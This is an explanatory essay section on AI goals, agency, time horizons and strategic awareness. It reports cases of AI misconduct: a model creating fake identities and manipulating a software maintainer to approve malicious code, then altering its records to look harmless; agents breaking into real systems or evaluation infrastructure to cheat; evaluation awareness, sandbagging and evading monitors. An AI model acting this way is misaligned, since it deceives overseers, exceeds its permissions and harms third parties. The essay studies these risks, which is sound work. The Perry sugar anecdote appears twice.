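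*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In one simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of each action, while the researchers varied how an unrewarded trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied bad ones, although the reward was the same in every run. Real training adjusts billions of weights rather than copying whole attempts, so the percentages above would not hold for a language model, but the direction of the change is more likely to.

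Teun van der Weij and colleagues are trying to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits changes in how common a trait is into the contributions of different training pressures. They tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because finding out what the grader rewards helps in both programming tests and legal exercises, whereas a trick for one kind of programming test is no use in a legal exercise.

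*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is, the more diverse the training must be. This is a problem for developers, because adding variety was the obvious remedy for an agent that learned to run right. If the coin moves around in training, always going right no longer reliably earns reward, but doing whatever scores still does.

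Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward is only one of several things such a model might pursue. The AI safety group uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a family of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluation, and argues that these are plausible because they are simple goals that need no roundabout reasoning. The group's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly consistent with fitness-seeking.

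LeCun is therefore right that nobody has to build an urge to dominate into AI, but training can produce goals that nobody chose. The evidence so far concerns a goal much less alarming than domination, and training can spread honesty by the same mechanism if honest attempts score better. Still, his argument depends on developers having both good intentions and knowledge of which traits go along with a high score, and they are only beginning to measure that.

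### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott's measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the mouse's cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it turns. Wandering at random is then a perfect strategy for reaching the black hole. MacDermott's rule about goals that a system cannot affect may exclude this case, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer depends on how the researcher sets up the model. With a second mouse, the calculations soon become impractical. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the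 first may be reasoning about the second in the same way.

Their best objection is that the same behavior fits several descriptions of the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each of these goals would lead to the same run through the maze, and the goal could always be described in more detail.

Looking inside a system does not settle the question, they argue, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned, and did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of a single model while it worked, but it does suggest that a detector built for one model may be useless on another.

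For safety, it may not matter whether an AI system really has a goal. If treating a model as a reward-seeker correctly predicts that it will break a promise, its developers have a reason to act, whether or not the model wants anything the way a person does. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures in this practical way, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

But the objection about description still matters in practice. "Get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour throughout training, and "be honest" and "do what the grader rewards" predict the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards honesty. A goal that explains everything a system has done so far may therefore not predict what it will do when circumstances change. Researchers can test rival descriptions by creating a situation in which they predict different behaviour. Langosco's team did this by moving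 the coin, and Højmark's did it by changing beliefs about the grader.

That works only for rivals somebody has thought of, and only where the situation is safe to create. Nobody can responsibly give an AI system real power over people to find out whether it would give the power back. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulations, like those pilots use to practise handling emergencies. They admit that the results are only as good as the simulation is realistic, and that people keep finding new uses for AI agents.

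## Agency: carrying out plans without step-by-step direction

An AI system with a bad goal can do little to pursue it if a person has to carry out every step. Suppose a language model in a chat window writes a bookkeeper a 20-step plan for closing the year's accounts, and the ninth step moves money to an account nobody recognises. The bookkeeper has to make that transfer by hand and can refuse. An AI agent with access to the accounting software could finish all 20 steps before the bookkeeper had read the plan.

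This protection works whatever the system's goals are and however general it is. But it depends on a person who understands each step and takes the time to think about it. If the bookkeeper has got used to following the plans without reading them, he or she will still send the money.

People give up the protection of directing each step because they would lose most of the benefit by keeping it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action. It also has to avoid accidents too quickly to consult a human controller. They add that, for now, people mostly set the goals of such systems, and the systems choose only intermediate aims and plans. Even so, a person who chooses only the destination no longer has a chance to object at each turn.

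### Definitions of agency applied to four cases

Researchers define agency in different ways. A thermostat, a chess engine, a chimpanzee and an AI agent are good test cases because which of them count as agents depends on the definition.

Carlsmith uses the term "agentic planning" for using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He includes AlphaZero, excludes thermostats, and is unsure how much planning is involved in many animals' behaviour. He also excludes a system that only writes out a plan, such as a language model continuing the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", unless it does so to promote some objective of its own. But a system can qualify even if it plans only after someone gives it a task, or can only answer questions.

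In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition. If someone wires it backwards, so that its signal for heat turns on the air conditioning, it will go on cooling a cold room. Santino, the stone-throwing chimpanzee, does meet it, since he changed his methods once his displays made the guide move visitors away. So does an AI agent that reads an error message and tries another command. Whether the chess engine AlphaZero meets it depends on whether its training counts as part of the system. If someone changed the rules, the finished program could not adapt, just as Deep Blue could not, but AlphaZero together with its training process would learn the new game.

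In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics that make an algorithmic system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a person in between, it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. The first two are the most relevant to acting without step-by-step direction.

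The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, builds on that list and proposes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is having states that a system seeks out and maintains.
- Autonomy is starting to act without a prompt from outside, and relying on what it has learned rather than on what a designer built in.
- Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else's help.
- Planning includes having learned that an outcome can be worth reaching for what it makes possible later.
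- Intentionality is acting for reasons that the system can reflect on and revise.

Dung does not combine these dimensions into a single score, because one system may be more agentic in some respects and less in others. ChatGPT without extra tools lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and it lacks efficacy because it only produces text. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, also lacks efficacy but scores highly on every other dimension.

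Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want a measure of agency that doesn't rise automatically with intelligence. They choose preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it gets without asking for clarification) and goal persistence (how well it keeps pursuing a goal by changing its approach when something fails). They propose to measure each one with probes that read a model's internal activity, and then to adjust it by

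h → h + αv,

where h is the activity in one layer of the network, v is a direction associated with, say, persistence, and α is how far to push. Software would change α until a second probe gave the desired reading. Regulators could then cap persistence or independence in risky settings, and insurers could charge more for agents that score highly. Boddy and Joseph have not tested any of this yet.

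*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency by kind rather than degree. Agency can be legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations. A company is a conventional example of collective, legal, non-human agency. Fourie considers it controversial whether a single AI system could ever be a legal agent, able to create rights and duties through its own actions. Fourie also considers it unlikely that any single AI system is a moral agent.

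The table applies each account to the four cases. Where a work does not discuss a case, the entry follows from its definition.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chimpanzee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | No | Yes, if it plans as AlphaZero does | Unclear | Yes, if its plans guide its actions |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Depends on whether training counts | Yes | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Acts directly, doesn't plan | Plans, affects only a game | Not an algorithm | Potentially high on all four |
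| Dung | A trace of goal-directedness at most | Has goals, little efficacy | Has at least the first four | Depends heavily on its software |
| Boddy and Joseph | Rigid and independent, not persistent | High on all three, within the game | Independent and persistent | Varies, and perhaps adjustable |
| Fourie | Non-human, no legal agency | Non-human, no legal agency | Some jurisdictions grant animals limited standing | Legal agency controversial |

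Some of these disagreements don't affect how risky an AI system is. Fourie describes a school of thought that grounds agency in the biological organisation of living things. Barandiaran and Almendros applied that standard in 2025 and concluded that current language models are not agents. Under it, a bacterium is an agent but a program that breaks into a bank is not, even though the bank loses just as much however the program is classified. Dung's intentionality matters more for whether an AI system deserves blame than for what it can do.

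Other disagreements do affect risk. Carlsmith would count a planner that can only answer questions as an agent, while Dung would give it no efficacy. Such a system can cause harm only through people, so the protection depends on how well they notice bad suggestions. Knight Capital's trading software, by contrast, didn't plan, but it acted on the market directly and nearly bankrupted the firm. Chan's list covers that kind of danger and Carlsmith's definition leaves it out. The omission is reasonable for his purpose, since the software did nothing to stop people from switching it off.

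Boddy and Joseph's separation of agency from intelligence is the idea here most open to dispute. A chess engine scores highly on all three of their dimensions and is harmless, so a cap on agency would have to depend on what a system can do and where. They designed the measure for language-model agents, so this is not an error on their part. Chai and Railton also argue that agency and intelligence develop together, because a system that acts can learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened. AlphaZero became a better player as its designers removed human input. If that holds for AI agents, limiting their agency will also limit their capabilities, and developers will be reluctant to do it.

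### METR's time horizon

None of these scales can yet be measured reliably, so the best-known measurements track something simpler, the length of the tasks an agent can finish alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

Skilled contractors first do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

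P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of h that fits best is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, P is one half. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, an agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

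A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes human contractors, not how long the agent works. An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The contractors know nothing about the project beforehand, so their two hours are closer to a new employee's than to an experienced colleague's.

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. METR later found that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. An update published on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now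 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, and roughly 17 months separate o3 from GPT-6 Astra.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But human workers differ a lot in speed, and a systematic error as large as that difference would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying the human time by a given factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026),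 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

The choice of tasks matters more than either of these corrections. METR's usual tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check the result. The November update also included work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer quickly, which is much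 easier for code than for a new research direction.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers messier work, using tasks from the company's own researchers. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, where they watch for faults while a model is learning. But they failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, the software that runs finished models for users. That is surprising because these agents are supposed to be best at writing code.

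OpenAI's success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours seems low next to METR's estimate of a working week, but METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations and on software that only the company uses. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it. OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide to how long people can leave an agent alone in an ordinary workplace.

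The success rate is also an imperfect measure, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably hand over more of those they expect to go well. The Rundown AI pointed out that an earlier set of success charts, from September, also left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

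In the September figures, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. The company would like to eliminate these interventions, but each one also gets somebody to look at what the agent is doing. Researchers often run several agents at once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, so fewer interventions will probably mean that each agent gets less attention.

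### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard for agents partly because of simple arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it will finish n steps with probability

pⁿ.

An agent that is 97% reliable at each step completes 20 steps about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰) and 100 steps about 5% of the time. LeCun used a version of this calculation in 2023 to argue that language models were bound to drift into error as their answers grew longer.

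Small gains in reliability therefore have large effects. At 97% reliability per step, the chance of success falls to one half after about 23 steps, and at 99% it does so after about 69. Cutting the error rate to a third makes the feasible task about three times as long, though few users would notice the difference on a single step.

The calculation also assumes that no mistake can ever be put right. Suppose the agent notices and corrects a share r of its mistakes. The chance that a step goes wrong and stays wrong is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of finishing becomes

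[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

If the agent is still 97% reliable but corrects four mistakes out of five, only 0.6% of its steps do lasting damage. It now completes 20 steps about 89% of the time and 100 steps about 55% of the time. The agent makes mistakes as often as before but can complete a task five times as long with about the same chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

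Neither formula describes real agents exactly, because both treat every step as equally risky and every mistake as independent. METR looked at GPT-5's performance on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If all the tasks had been equally hard and failures had been due only to chance, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times in a row on about one task in 64. Much of the failure must therefore come from tasks that contain something the model cannot do, and retrying those tasks won't help.

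Correcting mistakes also depends on getting feedback and being able to undo actions. When a program crashes, the agent can see where to look for the problem, but a poor choice of research topic may not become apparent for months. An agent can restore a file from a backup but can't recall a payment once someone has spent the money.

Better recovery from obstacles makes agents more useful, but it can also make them less safe. When an older agent hit an obstacle, it usually stopped or got stuck in a loop, and a person had to find out why. An agent that is good at recovering looks for another way, which is what a user wants when a website is down or a file has moved. But being denied access also shows up as a failed command, and an agent that has learned to work around failed commands may try to work around the denial too. Boddy and Joseph's goal persistence would measure this tendency, though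 reducing it would presumably also make the agent give up more easily on a broken test.

### What software and permissions supply

A time horizon describes a model together with its surrounding software, which METR calls a scaffold. Before the real test, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It also limits how much text the model may produce and how long it may run.

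Dung's dimensions of agency can come from different sources. The model supplies most of the planning, and the user usually supplies the goal. Autonomy can come from very simple software, such as a timer that tells a model to "check the inbox" every hour. ChatGPT waits for a prompt, but this system starts work without anyone asking. Efficacy comes from tools, such as a browser or a company's payment system. Carlsmith accepts that a planning agent could consist of several parts that are not agents on their own. People therefore cannot tell much about a system from the fact that its language model "only predicts text".

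Agency depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software around it. Each is nearly useless without the other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of agency comes from the model. A strong model can only describe what it would do unless it has a scaffold, and even an excellent scaffold won't keep a weak model on track for long. The larger change since 2019 has probably been in the models, because reliability, reasoning and recovery from mistakes depend mostly on them. But better software can still greatly improve an existing model's performance, as better handling of memory did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A test of a model in one scaffold may therefore underestimate what the same model will do in next year's scaffold.

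Permissions are separate from ability. The bookkeeper's employer could let an agent read the accounts, prepare payments for a person to approve, make payments below £500, or make any payment. The model and the scaffold might be identical in all four cases, but the harm they could do would be very different. Permissions are also much easier to control than goals, because a company can withdraw access to its bank account in minutes without knowing how a neural network works.

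The strictest arrangement, in which a person approves every action, soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions on a job that would take a person three hours. If someone spends 30 seconds checking each action, the checking takes three hours and 20 minutes. Dung distinguishes between a human "in the loop", where the AI system only presents information and the person acts on it, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and corrects a system that acts for itself. Agents save time mostly by moving people from the first position to the second, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make that change.

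A list of permissions also covers only what its author thought of. Permission to run code can allow many actions that nobody would have approved individually, and an agent that may send messages can ask a person to do what the agent is not allowed to do. Fourie describes an incident from a pre-release test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. While pursuing the goal of a cybersecurity exercise, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software and created several fake identities. Because it could not approve malicious code itself, it tried to persuade a maintainer to do so, and when challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

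## Strategic awareness: what AI systems know about their own situation

To get malicious code approved, Mythos 5 had to work out who could approve it and what might persuade them. This required an understanding of power, though only over one piece of software. A system that understood power more broadly could make similar plans for dealing with the people who decide what AI systems may do and whether they keep running.

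### Carlsmith's two test questions

According to Carlsmith, a planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment with reasonable accuracy. For example, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to keep people from switching it off. It must also use this knowledge when it makes plans. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, so there is no exact point at which a system acquires it.

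AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that beat leading human Go players, fails this test as AlphaZero does, because its model covers only the game and doesn't represent an extra processor or an off switch. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also fail, even though they model real streets with people in them, but he had not investigated them closely. As he understands it, a car plans its route on something like a digital map and makes short-term predictions about other traffic. It may predict that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, but not that the city council will ban driverless cars after an accident.

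An animal can fight hard against capture without having strategic awareness. A deer with its leg caught in a wire fence will struggle as hard against someone who has come to free it as against a hunter. If it could foresee what each person would do with control over it, it would keep still for the rescuer. The deer is responding to restraint, and evolution favoured that response because most things that hold a deer are about to eat it. Resistance is therefore poor evidence of strategic awareness. Nor does a lack of resistance show that awareness is missing, since a burglar who surrenders to armed police may fully understand the balance of power. Other animals may be harder to judge, and Carlsmith says it is unclear how much modelling and planning lie behind much of what animals do.

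### General knowledge, self-knowledge and plans

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of spilt sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell them about the mess. Eventually he realised that the torn bag was in his own cart. He had known all along that torn bags leave trails, but he stopped and rearranged the bag only when he learned that he was the shopper.

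The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, before he realized that he was that shopper. An AI system can be in a similar position. It might know that companies withdraw models that do badly in safety tests without knowing that it is such a model and that its current task is such a test. It might also know all of this and not change its behavior, as Perry might have done if he had not cared about the spilled sugar. Strategic awareness requires general knowledge of AI and power, knowledge of the system's own situation, and plans that depend on both.

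General knowledge is the easiest to establish. Language models learn from histories of coups, manuals of company law and a large literature on AI risk, so a leading model can give a competent answer to both of Carlsmith's questions. But this is weak evidence of strategic awareness, because a good library contains the same answers. In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems either did not plan in his sense or were not strategically aware. He added that a text predictor like OpenAI's GPT-3 would not qualify even with an excellent model of the world, unless it used that model to make plans.

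### Tests of self-knowledge

Situational awareness is an AI system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) treats it as a precondition for danger from power-seeking AI, and defines it as a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power that its developers had not intended it to have. The tests below do not depend on whether a model has conscious experience.

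A model can learn about its situation from its training text. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on the description of a test, without any examples of how to pass it. For instance, the training text might include a statement that a fictional chatbot always answers in German. When the researchers later asked a model to respond as that chatbot, it could do so in German. Researchers publish descriptions of their safety tests, and those descriptions may well end up in the training text of later models.

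Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the first large set of questions on the subject, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. Its more than 13,000 questions, in seven categories, test whether models can report facts about themselves, recognise text they have written, distinguish tests from real use, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. For example, an instruction might tell an AI to answer in one language and a human to answer in another, so a model can comply only by using the knowledge that it is an AI.

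All 16 models that Laine's team tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far behind people on some of the tasks. Models trained further as assistants did better than the text predictors they were built from, though not on tests of general knowledge. Training a model to be an assistant seems to help it connect itself with facts it already had, somewhat as Perry realized that he was the shopper spilling the sugar.

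*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that none of Laine's questions require a model to run or simulate itself, as predicting its own answer to a question would. The dataset also measures self-knowledge only when somebody asks for it. The models tested on it are now more than two years old, and later research has focused on whether a model can recognise a test, because safety testing depends on the answer.

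### Telling tests from real use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher probability of being a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

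*EvalDetectBench* (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and found that the frontier ones again did far better than chance. On some sets of test transcripts, three leading models gave an average probability above 0.83 that they were looking at a test. But the models disagreed on GDPval, a test made up of realistic office work. GPT-5.4 tended to discount signs of testing and focus on the realistic task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive.

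A model that can recognise a test when asked may never think about tests unprompted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing Claude Mythos 5.1, describes how often the model brought up a grader unprompted. At the start of reinforcement learning, its written reasoning referred to a grader in most of the longer programming episodes whose instructions did not mention one, and this rate changed little during training. In training meant to make the model honest and harmless, the rate was about 5% by the end. Anthropic considers the lower rate more worrying, because awareness of a grader in that training could undermine the company's oversight of the model's behaviour.

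A model's written reasoning can also leave out things it has represented internally. Anthropic used a tool that describes in words a network's internal activity at one point in a text. In one test, a simulated user who had become heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1 talked with it over many simulated months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending friends and a therapist. Neither the user nor the model mentioned a test, but the tool's description of the exchange was "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The possibility of a role-play appeared in the model's visible reasoning only much later, and briefly. The tool's descriptions come from another neural network and may be wrong in places. Anthropic also examined mostly transcripts from an early version of the model that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so these examples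 don't show how often this happens.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

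### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

AISI's 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, which it can do without believing it. The figure also covers only tests. If the model raised the same possibility in 96% of its ordinary conversations, its suspicions would not help it tell the two apart, and it might behave as carefully in real use as in a test. Needham's AUROC scores are more informative on this point because they account for false alarms as well as correct guesses.

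The figure also doesn't show what the model did next. Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to showing this. In the company's automated audit, one AI system sets up scenarios for the model under test. An investigating model then reads the results with tools for examining internal activity, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the model's awareness of a test and a concrete choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

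That is a much stricter standard than considering a possibility, which may be why the figure is less than half of AISI's. But it still isn't the share of tests in which the model behaved better than it would have otherwise. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, and finds even the 43% hard to interpret because of the system card's wording.

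A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always improve its behaviour and can make it worse. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model internally represented its surroundings as fake, recognised an opening to do something unauthorised, and did it. A system trying to look good for its examiners would have held back. The card also describes cases like the simulated user, in which the model recognised the test, never mentioned it and behaved well. It may have behaved well in order to pass, or out of a habit that would persist without a test, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone.

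### When the consequences are real

A model can correctly believe that it is in a test and still be badly wrong about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and the systems they broke into were real. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

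Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code approved also took place in a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm but treated it as serious.

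To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated copies of the original exercise and studied Mythos 5's reasoning. The model often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. That was true in these copies, but the model's reasons did not support the conclusion, just as they had not when the targets were real. The researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack in a given situation would harm real people, and it frequently attacked even in situations where its answer was yes. They found similar results in models from other companies.

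This is unusually direct evidence that a model can fail to use its self-knowledge when it plans. The model could describe its situation correctly when asked, yet it acted as though that description were wrong. One possible explanation is what Anthropic calls motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion suits its task and would reach a different one if the task changed. Deciding that the targets are simulated removes an obstacle to finishing the exercise. Anthropic found less of this in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5.

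A system that is bad at using what it knows about itself to plan is less able to outmanoeuvre people. This weakness is not reassuring, because the system can still attack someone by mistake, and people cannot rely on it to realise that it shouldn't.

### Self-knowledge in plans

Some systems use knowledge of their circumstances to pursue their goals. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Unlike anything AlphaGo could plan, this attempt took account of the system running the test. OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026, when they broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

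Researchers have looked harder for sandbagging, a less visible use of self-knowledge in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A model might do this so that its developers release it with fewer restrictions. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report from December 2025, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Anthropic checked 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 on tests of dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. Anthropic calls this a lightweight check, and it relied on the transcripts alone, so it would probably miss a model that underperformed without any visible sign.

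Ability is easier to test than inclination. In one test, Anthropic gives a model an ordinary job on a realistic computer system and instructs it to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in at most about 22% of attempts, the highest rate for any model the company had released by September. To succeed, a model has to use some knowledge about the monitor, which is part of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. But the model was instructed to deceive, and most attempts failed.

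The leading models therefore meet much of Carlsmith's definition. They have the general knowledge, know much about their own situation, and sometimes use this knowledge to get around an obstacle within a task. There is much less evidence that any of them plans to gain or keep power beyond the current task. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass a required human approval, but it slightly less often explored the limits of its permissions without a task-related reason. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish its work, rather than that it wants more control for its own sake.

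### How recognition weakens safety tests

People can trust a test of a calculator because the calculator does the same sum in the same way whoever is watching. A language model may pass a safety test because it generally behaves well, or because it behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. The more tests the model can recognise, the less a pass helps people tell which explanation is right.

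Suppose a model of the second sort recognises a share s of tests and misbehaves in a share b of those it doesn't recognise. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is

[1 − (1 − s)b]ⁿ,

while a model that always behaves well passes every time. Let b be 30%. If the unreliable model recognises no tests, it passes ten in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten clean results are about 35 times as likely from the well-behaved model. If it recognises 96% of tests, it passes all ten about 89% of the time. The same ten results are then only about 1.1 times as likely from the well-behaved model, and it would take nearly 300 clean tests to provide as much evidence as ten did before.

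Using 96% for s is the most alarming way to read AISI's figure, because a model that merely considers whether it is being tested may not change its behaviour. But nobody outside the companies knows what value to use instead, and the companies may not know either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Bad results keep much more of their value as evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat an attack in a simulation as important evidence even if the model believed that nobody could get hurt. Mythos 5 gave the same sort of poor reasons for believing it was in a simulation whether or not it was in one, so a model that attacks targets it believes are simulated might also attack real ones.

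More realistic tests help, but Anthropic admits that flaws in its simulated computer systems can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Another approach is to aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this behaviour in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test without making the results any less informative.

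Researchers can measure whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by keeping the scenario fixed and altering the model's internal representation of being in a test. This is better than comparing transcripts in which the model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't, because clumsy or extreme scenarios arouse more suspicion and may also change behaviour on their own. When Anthropic suppressed the representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

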